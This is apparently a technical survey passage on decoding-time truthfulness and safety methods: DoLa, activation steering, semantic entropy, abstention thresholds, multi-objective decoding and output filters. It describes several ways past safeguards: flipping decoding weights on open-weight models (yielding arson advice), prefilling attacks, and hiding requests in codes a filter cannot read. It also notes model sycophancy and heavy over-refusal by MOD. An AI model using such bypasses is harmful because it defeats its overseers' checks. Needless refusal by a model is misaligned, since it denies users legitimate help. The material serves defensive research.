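The combined score hides a large drop in how often the 33-billion-parameter model declined to answer. Without DoLa, it replied "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions, which counts as truthful but uninformative. With DoLa, it did so for only 8.2%, and informativeness rose from 69.0% to 92.4%. The answers it did give were more reliable, with the share of true answers rising from about 39% to 53% when "no comment" replies are excluded. But overall truthfulness fell, because the share of all questions that received a false answer rose from 37.5% to 43.6%. An operator who considers a false answer worse than none would call this a setback.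 For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the model declined to comment without DoLa, but with DoLa it claimed that they make it harder to hide.

Later results are mixed. *REAL* (2025), a paper on steering models through their activations, reports that DoLa raised one Llama model's multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA from 28.5% to 33.7% but lowered another's from 35.4% to 34.3%. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) warns that contrasting layers at every token can disturb easy predictions, especially in long texts, and trains a policy to decide when to do it. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different rule to choose the earlier layer and gets results comparable to DoLa's and sometimes better. These are modest refinements, and much of the testing still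 uses small, old models. For example, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) compares DoLa with newer methods on LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The gains may not carry over to current frontier models.

Another problem, as Huang points out, is that a token's probability may grow from layer to layer because the model is following an instruction or becoming more confident in a mistake, and not only because it is retrieving a fact. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation the model learned in training.

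### Shifting internal activations

Inference-time intervention changes the model's internal activations, so strictly speaking it acts before decoding. It produces a different token distribution, which any sampling rule can then use. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, targeted attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The method has a preparation stage and a step that runs at every token:

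1. Collect questions with answers labelled true or false, and record each head's activations at the end of each answer.
2. For each head, train an activation probe to tell true answers from false ones.
3. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes (48 in the main setting).
4. For each of these heads, find the direction from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones.
5. While the model writes, shift each chosen head's output along its direction.

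For one head with output x, the shift is

x′ = x + α σ θ

where θ is the direction, σ is the usual spread of activations along it, and α sets the strength. The added vector is constant, so a developer can build it into the model's parameters at almost no running cost.

Li and colleagues' results are the closest these methods come to honesty in the strict sense. In LLaMA-7B, the probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, which suggests that the model holds information its answers don't reflect. Part of this gap would probably exist even in a perfectly honest model, because judging an existing answer is easier than writing a true one, and a probe that guessed would be right half the time. A probe can also pick up a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training questions.

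The intervention raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Shifting LLaMA-7B in random directions barely changed its score, so the choice of directions matters. But when Li and colleagues limited each method to 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, putting example answers in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 49.5%, while the intervention raised it to 43.5%. Using both gave 51.4%. A developer should therefore try a better prompt first, especially since it needs no access to the model's internals.

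Stronger shifts made the model answer "I have no comment" more often, whereas DoLa made LLaMA-33B give that answer less often. The gains were smaller on other kinds of questions. With directions learned from TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

Newer work suggests the approach also works on later small models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that truth directions from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B steer the post-trained versions with similar effects. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) raised the combined TruthfulQA score of Llama 3 8B by about 17% while keeping informativeness above 96%. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) criticizes the original method for using the same steering strength everywhere,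 which can turn correct answers into wrong ones. Its alternative adjusts the strength and does not steer answers that appear correct.

### Comparing several answers

Self-consistency works without access to the model's internals. The system draws several answers to the same question, groups them by conclusion, and returns the most common conclusion. This can beat greedy decoding when the right answer has many wordings, because their small probabilities add up, as they did for the ten refusal openings in the temperature example.

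The amount of disagreement also carries information. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may give the correct protein variant on one draw and a similar, wrong one on the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such errors confabulations, meaning answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, because they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. To detect them, a system can compute semantic entropy:

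1. Draw several answers, typically ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller model trained for this task.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

When only the text of the answers is available, the formula, as *HalluScan* (2026) gives it, is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, then

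H = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning and log 10, or 2.30 nats, if all ten have different meanings. The grouping matters because a system that compared only the text would also give a score of 2.30 to ten answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. A random wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a random right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy based on exact wording. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When some answers gave 1998 as the launch date of a television service and others gave 1 October 1998, it treated them as different meanings and wrongly signalled a confabulation.

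Calculating semantic entropy takes considerable compute, because each question needs ten answers and up to 45 pairwise comparisons. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces this by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal states, but this again requires access to those states.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy is 0 when a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, just as it is for a fact the model consistently gets right. Such repeated errors are common. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), all samples had the same meaning for 39% of wrongly answered questions in a set of ambiguous questions, and the share rose as high as 99% on financial summaries. *Semantic Energy* (2025) found that, in some datasets, nearly half of the cases with full agreement were wrong.

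Samples sometimes agree by chance. If a wrong answer has a probability of 90%, ten samples will all repeat it 35% of the time. More samples would expose that uncertainty, but not a misconception the model learned from its training data. As Huang notes, agreement between samples from one model is weaker evidence than agreement with a reliable outside source. A low temperature makes the problem worse. In *HACK* (2025), Mistral models produced more high-certainty errors at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

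Token probabilities help identify some of these errors. *From Tokens to Semantics* reports that, among questions with full agreement, uncertainty about individual tokens was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of seven datasets. Even so, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers had lower uncertainty than a typical right answer.

Rewording the question can also help. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under some rewording from those that persist under every rewording. It calls the persistent kind "confabulation", almost the reverse of how Farquhar and colleagues use the term, so comparing detection rates requires checking which definition applies.

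### When to abstain

A system that detects uncertainty still has to decide whether to answer. The right choice depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points, so an answer with 70% confidence has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and the system should abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose putting this rule into the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. (Their text gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

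Most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of the 1,000 questions on a test. If it abstains on the rest, it scores 60%. If it guesses and is right a tenth of the time, it scores 64% but makes 360 false statements. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each mistake lost 3, the guessing model would score −440 and the abstaining model 600. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimize for the usual scores therefore train their models to guess when unsure.

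Training can instead encourage a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A system built around an already trained model has to withhold the model's answer when a measure of uncertainty is too high.

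In the example with groups of 7, 2 and 1, the most common answer has 70% of the samples. The rule at t = 0.75 would call for abstention if that share were the answer's chance of being right, but the two are not the same. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) found that models reported average confidence of 74% to 97% on tasks where their actual error ranged from 3% to 80%.

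### Abstention with statistical guarantees

Recent methods choose the threshold from labelled examples, much as the token filter in the previous section did, but they limit errors among the answers that the system gives. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, do this for any uncertainty score, including semantic entropy. The developer chooses α, the highest acceptable error rate among given answers, and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and then:

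1. fixes a list of K candidate thresholds before looking at any results
2. runs the model on questions with known answers, and records each answer's uncertainty and whether it is right
3. counts, for each threshold, the n answers that the system would give and the m of those that are wrong
4. computes an upper bound on the true error rate, such as m/n + √( log(K/δ) / 2n )
5. picks the highest threshold whose bound is at most α, or reports that the target is out of reach.

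Suppose α is 10%, δ is 5%, and there are 20 candidate thresholds. If one of them lets through 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the threshold fails because the bound is 10.5%. With 2,000 answers and 100 errors, the bound is 8.9%, and the threshold passes. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for counts of this kind, gives about 7% for the smaller sample, so it is usually the better choice.

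Dividing δ among the K thresholds corrects for testing many of them and keeping the most generous one that passes. Dong and Shinnou's proof depends on this correction, but their printed algorithm omits it and takes its thresholds from the observed scores. A developer who wants the guarantee should follow the proof.

No such method can avoid heavy abstention when the model is often wrong. If its overall error rate is μ and the target is α, the system must decline at least

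(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all questions. On TriviaQA, the smaller models in Kotte's tests were wrong 44.1% of the time on average. Out of 1,000 questions, a perfect uncertainty score would keep all 559 right answers and could add 62 wrong ones before the error rate reached 10%. The system would answer 621 questions and decline 379. On another question set, NQ Open, the minimum was 78.2%. A real uncertainty score ranks answers imperfectly, so it will usually have to decline even more.

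This guarantee, like the token filter's, assumes that future questions resemble the labelled ones. Kotte applied thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate exceeded the target, and the system missed the target in 14 of them. The guarantee also depends on accurate labels, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an exact-match check can count a valid answer as wrong because the reference list omits it.

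Even when the guarantee holds, it is again only an average over all subjects, and it doesn't show how useful the system is. A system that answers 100 questions out of 1,000 and gets 50 wrong makes a false statement in only 5% of cases, yet half its answers are false. A test report should therefore give both the share of questions answered and the error rate among those answers.

A model can abstain on part of a question and still answer the rest. Conformal factuality, which Huang describes, splits a draft into separate claims and removes the least reliable ones. A user who asks when and where a treaty was signed could still get the place if only the date is doubtful.

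### Deception and answers that please the user

Farquhar and colleagues exclude lies told in pursuit of a reward from the errors semantic entropy is meant to catch. A model that had learned to give a particular false answer would repeat it in every sample and appear certain. The same applies to answers shaped to please the user. If a user writes, "I'm sure bleach and vinegar are safe together," and the model agrees in all ten samples, the entropy is 0. A calibrated abstention threshold would help only if the labelled questions included such messages and the uncertainty score was sensitive to them.

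Inference-time intervention looks more promising because its probes read the model's internal states. Li and colleagues mention the risk that training a model to please annotators could reward deception. But they derived their directions from questions about common misconceptions, and success on those questions doesn't establish that the directions would reveal or correct a deliberate falsehood.

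Developers can test for flattery more directly by asking each factual question three times: once neutrally, once with the user favouring the right answer, and once with the user favouring a wrong one. If the answer changes to match the user's opinion, the model is flattering the user. This test would not detect a falsehood that the model tells every user.

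## Balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, and the limits of decoding alone

Each method described so far steers towards a single score, whether for safety, quality or truth. A chat assistant has several aims, and pursuing only one can ruin the others. For example, an assistant that refuses everything gets a perfect score for harmlessness but is not helpful. Developers can combine the aims at decoding time by adding scores together, mixing the outputs of several models, or maximizing helpfulness within a limit on harm. How well this works helps show whether decoding could enforce an assistant's aims without any other safeguard.

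### Adding scores together

The simplest approach gives each aim its own reward model and adds the scores with weights:

score = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × harmlessness

*DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) uses a sum like this to guide decoding. At each step, the method takes the most likely continuations, extends each by a few dozen tokens to see where it leads, and picks the one with the best combination of probability and score. People judged the replies it produced with MPT-7B-Instruct, a model that is now old. The test prompts came from HarmfulQ, which contains only malicious questions, and HH-RLHF, which has separate test sets for harmlessness and helpfulness.

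| Weights (harmless, helpful) | Harmless on HarmfulQ | Harmless on HH-RLHF | Helpful on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| 1, 0 | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 100% | 57% | 34% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 77% | 57% | 48% |
| 0, 1 | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| One reward model trained on both | 100% | 67% | 67% |

Changing the weights shifts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, but equal weights still let through harmful replies to almost a quarter of the malicious questions. A single reward model trained on both kinds of data did better than equal weights on all three measures, though that advantage may not be general. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models trained on both aims do not consistently match specialized ones. It also found, surprisingly, that the model trained for harmlessness beat the one trained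 for helpfulness on adversarial tests of helpfulness, including factual accuracy. Developers therefore have reason to try both a single combined reward model and a weighted combination of specialized ones.

Weights can also be misleading when the scores have different scales. In *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026), a small model drafts seven candidates for the next step of a reply, and three scorers rate them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Within a typical group of candidates, the standard deviation was 0.0050 for the harmlessness scores and 0.0008 for the honesty scores. With equal weights, harmlessness would have had about 52% of the influence on the choice and honesty about 9%.

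Subtracting each scorer's average over the candidates and dividing by its standard deviation puts the scorers on a common scale before the weights are applied. When Karmakar and colleagues turned this normalization off, the honesty rating fell from 0.66 to 0.41 and the quality rating from 0.79 to 0.60, while safety hardly changed. The test removed normalization from the whole system, including a later step that combines two kinds of rating, so unequal scales among the scorers may not account for the entire drop.

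### Mixing models trained for different aims

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), from Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, needs no reward model while it runs. It starts from several versions of a model, each trained for one aim, and multiplies their token probabilities:

q(token) ∝ p₁(token)^w₁ × p₂(token)^w₂

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose a version trained for helpfulness gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, while a version trained for harmlessness gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, the mixture gives "Sure" 40% and "Sorry" 60%. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, "Sure" rises to 62%. MOD picks the highest-scoring token, so this change in the weights would turn a refusal into compliance.

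The formula follows from the KL-regularized target in the section on choosing among replies. If training has worked perfectly, each version gives a reply y the probability p(y) exp(rᵢ(y)/β) / Zᵢ, where p is the model they all started from and rᵢ is the reward for one aim. Raising these to the powers w₁ and w₂ and multiplying them gives

p(y) exp( (w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y)) / β ) / constant

which is the ideal distribution for the weighted reward. The result is exact for complete replies. MOD applies it one token at a time, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the output worse.

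In a test with versions of Llama 2 7B trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of a model made by averaging the versions' parameters. Retraining for the chosen weights balanced harmlessness with humour better, but a developer would have to repeat it for every new set of weights. Another test combined a coding model with one trained for safety and one for general quality. Weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15 raised the coding model's score from 41.7 to 45.1 and cut its toxicity score from 5 to 0.58. Roughly equal weights cut the coding score to 22.0, so developers need to test their chosen weights on every ability they care about.

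MOD has to run a separate model for each objective, and the models must share a vocabulary. Storing each model as a small set of changes to a common base model reduces memory use.

### Setting a limit on harm

Weights have no natural meaning, and a developer may find it easier to state how much harm is acceptable. Chittepu and colleagues derive the weight from such a limit in a method called Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA). A reward model scores helpfulness, r, a separate cost model scores harm, c, and the system ranks replies by

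r − λc

where λ is the penalty for each unit of harm. Suppose reply A has a reward of 2.0 and a harm cost of 0.8, and reply B has a reward of 1.5 and a cost of 0.1. With λ = 0.5, A wins by 1.6 to 1.45. With λ = 1, B wins by 1.4 to 1.2. The preference flips where the two scores are equal:

2.0 − 0.8λ = 1.5 − 0.1λ, so λ = 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71

To choose λ, the developer sets a harm budget, τ, and looks for the distribution with the highest average reward, minus the usual charge for KL divergence, whose average cost is at most τ. For any fixed λ, the best distribution is again the KL-regularized target, with r − λc in place of r. Its average cost can only fall or stay level as λ rises, because a larger penalty shifts probability towards replies with lower costs. This turns a search over all possible distributions into a search for one number:

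1. Draw several replies from the base policy to each of a set of calibration prompts. (Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 replies each.)
2. Score every reply for reward and cost.
3. For a trial value of λ, weight each reply by exp((r − λc)/β) and compute the average cost.
4. Raise λ if the cost is over budget, lower it if there is room to spare, and repeat until the cost meets the budget. If it is within budget at λ = 0, no penalty is needed.

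The 2,000 prompts are only a sample, so the researchers repeated the search on 10,000 random resamplings of them and kept a value of λ near the top of the resulting range. This took about two minutes. They recommend setting N in best-of-N to at least the number of replies per calibration prompt, since otherwise the penalty will not suit the selection.

The next table gives their results for Llama 3.2 3B with best-of-20. Lower costs are safer, and they can be negative.

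| Harm budget τ | Penalty λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

With the penalty for a budget of −4.00, the system would still choose reply A in the example above, but at −4.25 it would choose B. At −4.50, the penalty is so large that helpfulness barely affects the choice. No penalty can meet a budget of −5.00, because selection cannot produce safer replies than the ones the model writes.

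The budget limits only the average harm score. If 99 replies score −5 and one scores +45, the average is −4.5, which is within a budget of −4.25 even though one reply is extremely harmful. *Safety Game* (2025) instead sets a limit for each prompt, so safe replies to one user can't make up for a dangerous reply to another. It adds a safe default reply to the candidates and uses linear programming to find the most helpful choice whose risk stays within a fixed margin of the default's. The method still depends on accurate risk scores, and if it can choose at random among candidates, it can occasionally return a risky reply.

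### How close LARA came to fine-tuning

Chittepu and colleagues compared best-of-20 under LARA with two ways of fine-tuning the same model. Safe-RLHF uses reinforcement learning with a reward model, a cost model and a harm budget, while SafeDPO trains directly on pairs of better and worse replies. They used 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails and two kinds of judge for the comparison.

A separate pair of 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models scored LARA's replies as more helpful than those of SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, another fine-tuning method, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe-RLHF first and put LARA roughly level with SafeDPO. These results come from a small model, and LARA generated 20 replies for each one it returned.

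The measured effect of the penalty depended on the judge. The reward and cost models rated best-of-20 as highly harmful with λ = 0 and much safer with the calibrated value, while GPT-4o-mini gave similar ratings at every λ. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings both reflect a single judgment of overall quality, since they had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized models. That is plausible, but the penalty may also have improved the cost score without making a difference a reader would notice. Human ratings could help settle this.

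The token-level versions did worse. The specialized models rated ARGS, controlled decoding and a related method less helpful but more harmless than the model before any preference training. These methods also lack LARA's guarantee, because they only approximate the ideal distribution over complete replies. Matching it token by token would take far too much computation. A λ calibrated on complete replies is therefore a sensible starting point but does not ensure that the average cost stays within the budget.

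### Does steering beat the plain model?

Karmakar and colleagues ran a useful test of whether a developer can leave safety entirely to decoding. They compared Swiss-Knife with four other methods and with the same Qwen 2.5 7B model without steering. Each system answered 120 prompts under seven sets of weights, and a larger Qwen model gave the replies three ratings. Balance is the harmonic mean of those ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

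| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| No steering | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best-of-N | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Parameter averaging | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

Only Swiss-Knife had a better balance than the plain model, and it was slightly less safe. MOD had the highest safety rating, but it refused 66.6% of the prompts, compared with 29.9% for the plain model. The safety rating does not reward refusals directly, but a refusal contains little that a judge could call harmful. The plain model was already quite safe, which left little room for improvement. The test also covered only one family of models, so the methods might rank differently on others. Still, adding a steering method does not guarantee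 a better assistant.

### What a scorer can recognize

Steering can avoid only the harm that the scorer recognizes. If the model understands a code or an obscure language and the scorer does not, a user can hide a harmful request in it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a version of this for filters. They construct models that can unlock a hidden request by doing a fixed amount of computation. Under cryptographic assumptions, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell such a request from an innocent one. They concede that these models may behave in contrived ways. The theorem shows that no fast filter works for every possible model, but it does not measure how often filters fail on the models people use.

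Judging a request is often easier than answering it well, so a scorer need not match the model in everything. The model could even act as its own scorer. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *OpenSafeIntent*. They showed models ambiguous requests that the models had previously answered unsafely, without those answers, and asked whether each request called for a full answer, a limited one or a refusal. Some models, notably GPT-5.4, often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so using them as scorers might prevent some of these failures. Other models often chose a full answer again, so their scores would repeat the mistake.

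A scorer as large as the model also requires a lot of computation. An activation probe requires much less and can use the model's internal computations, whereas Ball and colleagues' argument concerns filters without access to them. But a probe detects only the patterns it learned from its training examples.

### Who is asking, and what came before

The same reply can be safe for one user and dangerous for another. A warning that mixing bleach and vinegar gives off chlorine gas is normally safe to give, but it becomes useful to a user who has just said that they want to hurt a neighbour. A scorer that is given only the reply can't distinguish the two cases.

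Giving the scorer the whole conversation and any verified facts about the user partly solves this difficulty. A hospital's pharmacists could then have a looser limit on drug information than anonymous visitors. The scorer still cannot tell whether an unverified claim is true, or connect requests that one person sends from several accounts. Safety training has the same limits, because a trained model also has only the text it is given.

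Intent is hard to judge even within a single message. Uppaal and colleagues gave 20 models 115 ambiguous requests, each worded five ways. On average, all five replies were safe for 53% of requests, all five were unsafe for 21%, and safety varied with the wording for 25%. A scorer built from a similar model might be just as sensitive to wording.

### Harm in a series of actions

Many models now work as agents, acting through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. An office agent might open a customer database, copy some records into a file and email the file to an outside address. The harm comes from sending those records to that address, even though each step is routine and no token in the commands is harmful.

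A value function could in principle cover an agent's actions, because the final score can apply to a whole task as well as to a single reply. In practice, the estimate would have to predict what each tool will return, which depends partly on the outside world. The system also cannot resample an email after the agent has sent it. It is more practical to check each complete action before it runs, along with a record of earlier actions, and to limit the agent's permissions. The check is a filter outside the sampling rule, and the permissions apply whatever tokens the model chooses.

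### Side effects and delay

Steering a model towards one aim can also change behaviours that the developer did not intend to change. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, shifted the internal activations of three small models to strengthen or weaken one behaviour at a time, and measured the effect on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but the strongest exceeded a full point in one model.

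Steering effects were not always symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Developers sometimes check how similar a steering direction is to the refusal direction, assuming that low similarity means the steering won't affect safety. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusals.

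However, side effects are partly predictable. Ong and colleagues modelled how a shift spreads through the layers and, without running the steered model, correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases. Side effects can also be mild. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests largely preserved their general abilities and their safety on harmful requests. The paper still recommends testing related behaviours and resistance to adversarial attacks, not just the intended effect.

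These studies concern shifts in activations. A method that changes token probabilities may have different side effects, but it needs the same kind of testing. Methods that intervene only when a risk score crosses a threshold leave more ordinary replies unchanged.

The extra computation can slow generation substantially. In Karmakar and colleagues' tests, the plain model generated 24.5 tokens per second, MOD 8.1, ARGS 4.1 and Swiss-Knife 2.1. A 400-token reply would therefore take 16 seconds without steering and more than three minutes with Swiss-Knife. Using one scorer instead of three raised Swiss-Knife's speed to 4.8 tokens per second. Better software and smaller scorers would reduce the delay, which matters less for background tasks. Training, by contrast, takes the same amount of computation however many replies the model later generates.

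### What decoding does well

Decoding's main advantage is that developers can change its aims quickly. Swapping one of Swiss-Knife's scorers takes 0.05 milliseconds. If a new law requires more caution about medical advice, an operator can tighten the harm budget and recalibrate the same day, provided the existing cost model covers that kind of harm. If it doesn't, someone has to train a new cost model, even though the main model needs no retraining.

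The same model can also serve different users under different limits. A homework helper for children and a tool for security researchers could share one set of parameters but use different penalties. Training a separate model for each group would be expensive, and one model trained as a compromise might suit neither.

How finely developers can adjust the balance is less certain. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that developers can shift between aims in a controlled and predictable way when a system chooses among candidate continuations at sentence and paragraph breaks. Swiss-Knife's weights had much less effect. Putting all the weight on honesty gave an honesty rating of 0.649, while two mixed settings reached 0.694.

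Access also limits these advantages. Many commercial services no longer let developers change the sampling settings, although developers can still choose among complete replies. With an open-weight model, an attacker can remove the steering or reverse it. Shi and colleagues gave the model trained for harmlessness a weight of −4 and the helpful one a weight of 5. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the mixture gave advice on setting fire to a house. Reversed steering can also push a safety-trained model towards harm, but if decoding is the only safeguard, an attacker only has to switch it off.

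### Training the model to write safe replies

Training can change which replies the model is likely to write. Older safety training mostly taught models either to comply or to refuse, so the result depended heavily on how a request sounded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compare two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the more neutral wording and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

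Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the reply instead of the user's apparent intent. During reinforcement learning, each reply to a safety-related request receives

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. In a made-up case, full instructions for something dangerous might score 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with useful alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Under LARA's formula, enough extra helpfulness can always outweigh a fixed penalty. Under this one, it cannot rescue a reply with a safety score of zero.

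A developer could use the same product to rank replies in best-of-N sampling, but that helps only if the base policy already writes safe, useful replies fairly often. Training can make such replies common.

Yuan and colleagues, all at OpenAI, trained two otherwise matched models, one with safe completions and one with refusals. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe and 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%. For malicious requests about illegal activity, an automatic grader found slightly more unsafe replies from the safe-completion model, although its failures were generally less severe.

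A second comparison tested GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, against o3. Among unsafe replies to requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differed in many other ways, so safe-completion training may explain only part of the gap. Neither comparison included a decoding method, so LARA's tests against Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO are more direct evidence on the choice between training and decoding.

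Safe-completion training teaches a model to answer some risky requests in general terms, without practical details, but later results show that such answers can still be unsafe. Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models on ambiguous requests and found that 58% of these high-level replies were unsafe, no better than the 52% for direct answers, because even a general answer can reveal a useful method or weak point. Replies that first turned the request into a safer task and then helped with it concretely were unsafe only 19% of the time. The exact rates are uncertain because the automatic grader's harm ratings for ambiguous requests differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, but the gap between 58% and 19% is large.

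Decoding methods are starting to aim for the same kind of reply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's activations so that the model still refuses harmful requests but explains why and offers constructive alternatives.

Training and decoding can also work together. In a test on Dolly v2 3B, Huang and colleagues found that with DeAL alone, 83% of replies to malicious questions were harmless and 53% of replies to ordinary questions were helpful. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model gave 80% and 70%. Using both gave 93% and 70%, so adding DeAL to the trained model improved safety without reducing helpfulness.

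Decoding can help most where training is weak. Safety training tends to act mainly on the first few words of a reply, so prefilling attacks can sometimes get past it. Huang and colleagues tried a simple prefilling attack on MPT-7B-Instruct, ending each malicious question with the opening of a compliant answer. Only 17% of replies were harmless without a defence and 20% with a safety instruction in the prompt, compared with 73% under DeAL. The other 27% were harmful even though DeAL was steering for harmlessness alone and every question was malicious.

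## Building filters for requests and replies

A filter outside the sampling rule can still block harmful replies that get past DeAL's steering, whatever tokens led to them. Filters differ mainly in what they read and whether they act before the user sees the reply. These two choices affect what a filter can catch, how long users wait and how much computation the operator pays for.

### What a filter reads and when it acts

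The designs below are common, and one system may combine several of them.

| Design | What it reads | When it acts | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The request | Before the model starts | An ordinary-looking request that leads to a harmful reply |
| Output filter | The reply | Before the user receives it | A reply whose meaning depends on the request |
| Exchange classifier | The request and the reply together | During or after writing | Harm spread over several conversations |
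| Streaming filter | The text so far | While the user is reading | Harm that becomes clear only late in the reply |
| Activation probe | The model's internal states | Before or during writing | Cases unlike its training examples |
| Review after the reply | Whole conversations, sometimes many at once | After the user has the answer | It cannot take the answer back |

An output filter receives only the model's reply, which is sometimes not enough to determine whether the reply is safe. For example, "Yes, you can leave it on overnight" is fine advice about a night light but lethal advice about a charcoal grill in a bedroom. An exchange classifier also receives the question, but it has more text to process.

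A filter that waits for the complete reply can judge all of the text, but the user sees nothing until the model has finished. A streaming filter avoids that wait but has to judge unfinished text, as a value function does.

Some checks run inline, so the model waits for a verdict before it continues. Others run asynchronously, alongside the model, which adds no delay, but the verdict may come too late. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that runs activation probes either way. The delay from an inline probe is roughly the number of internal states it reads at each step multiplied by the time needed to copy and score each one. On vLLM, a popular program for serving models, one slow inline probe can delay every request in the same batch. vLLM will also usually generate at least one more token after a probe stops a reply.

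The operator must decide what happens when a check times out. A system that fails open lets the reply continue, as Microsoft's does when its filtering is down. A system that fails closed stops the reply. Khatri recommends failing open for quality checks and failing closed where an unchecked reply would be worse than a truncated one.

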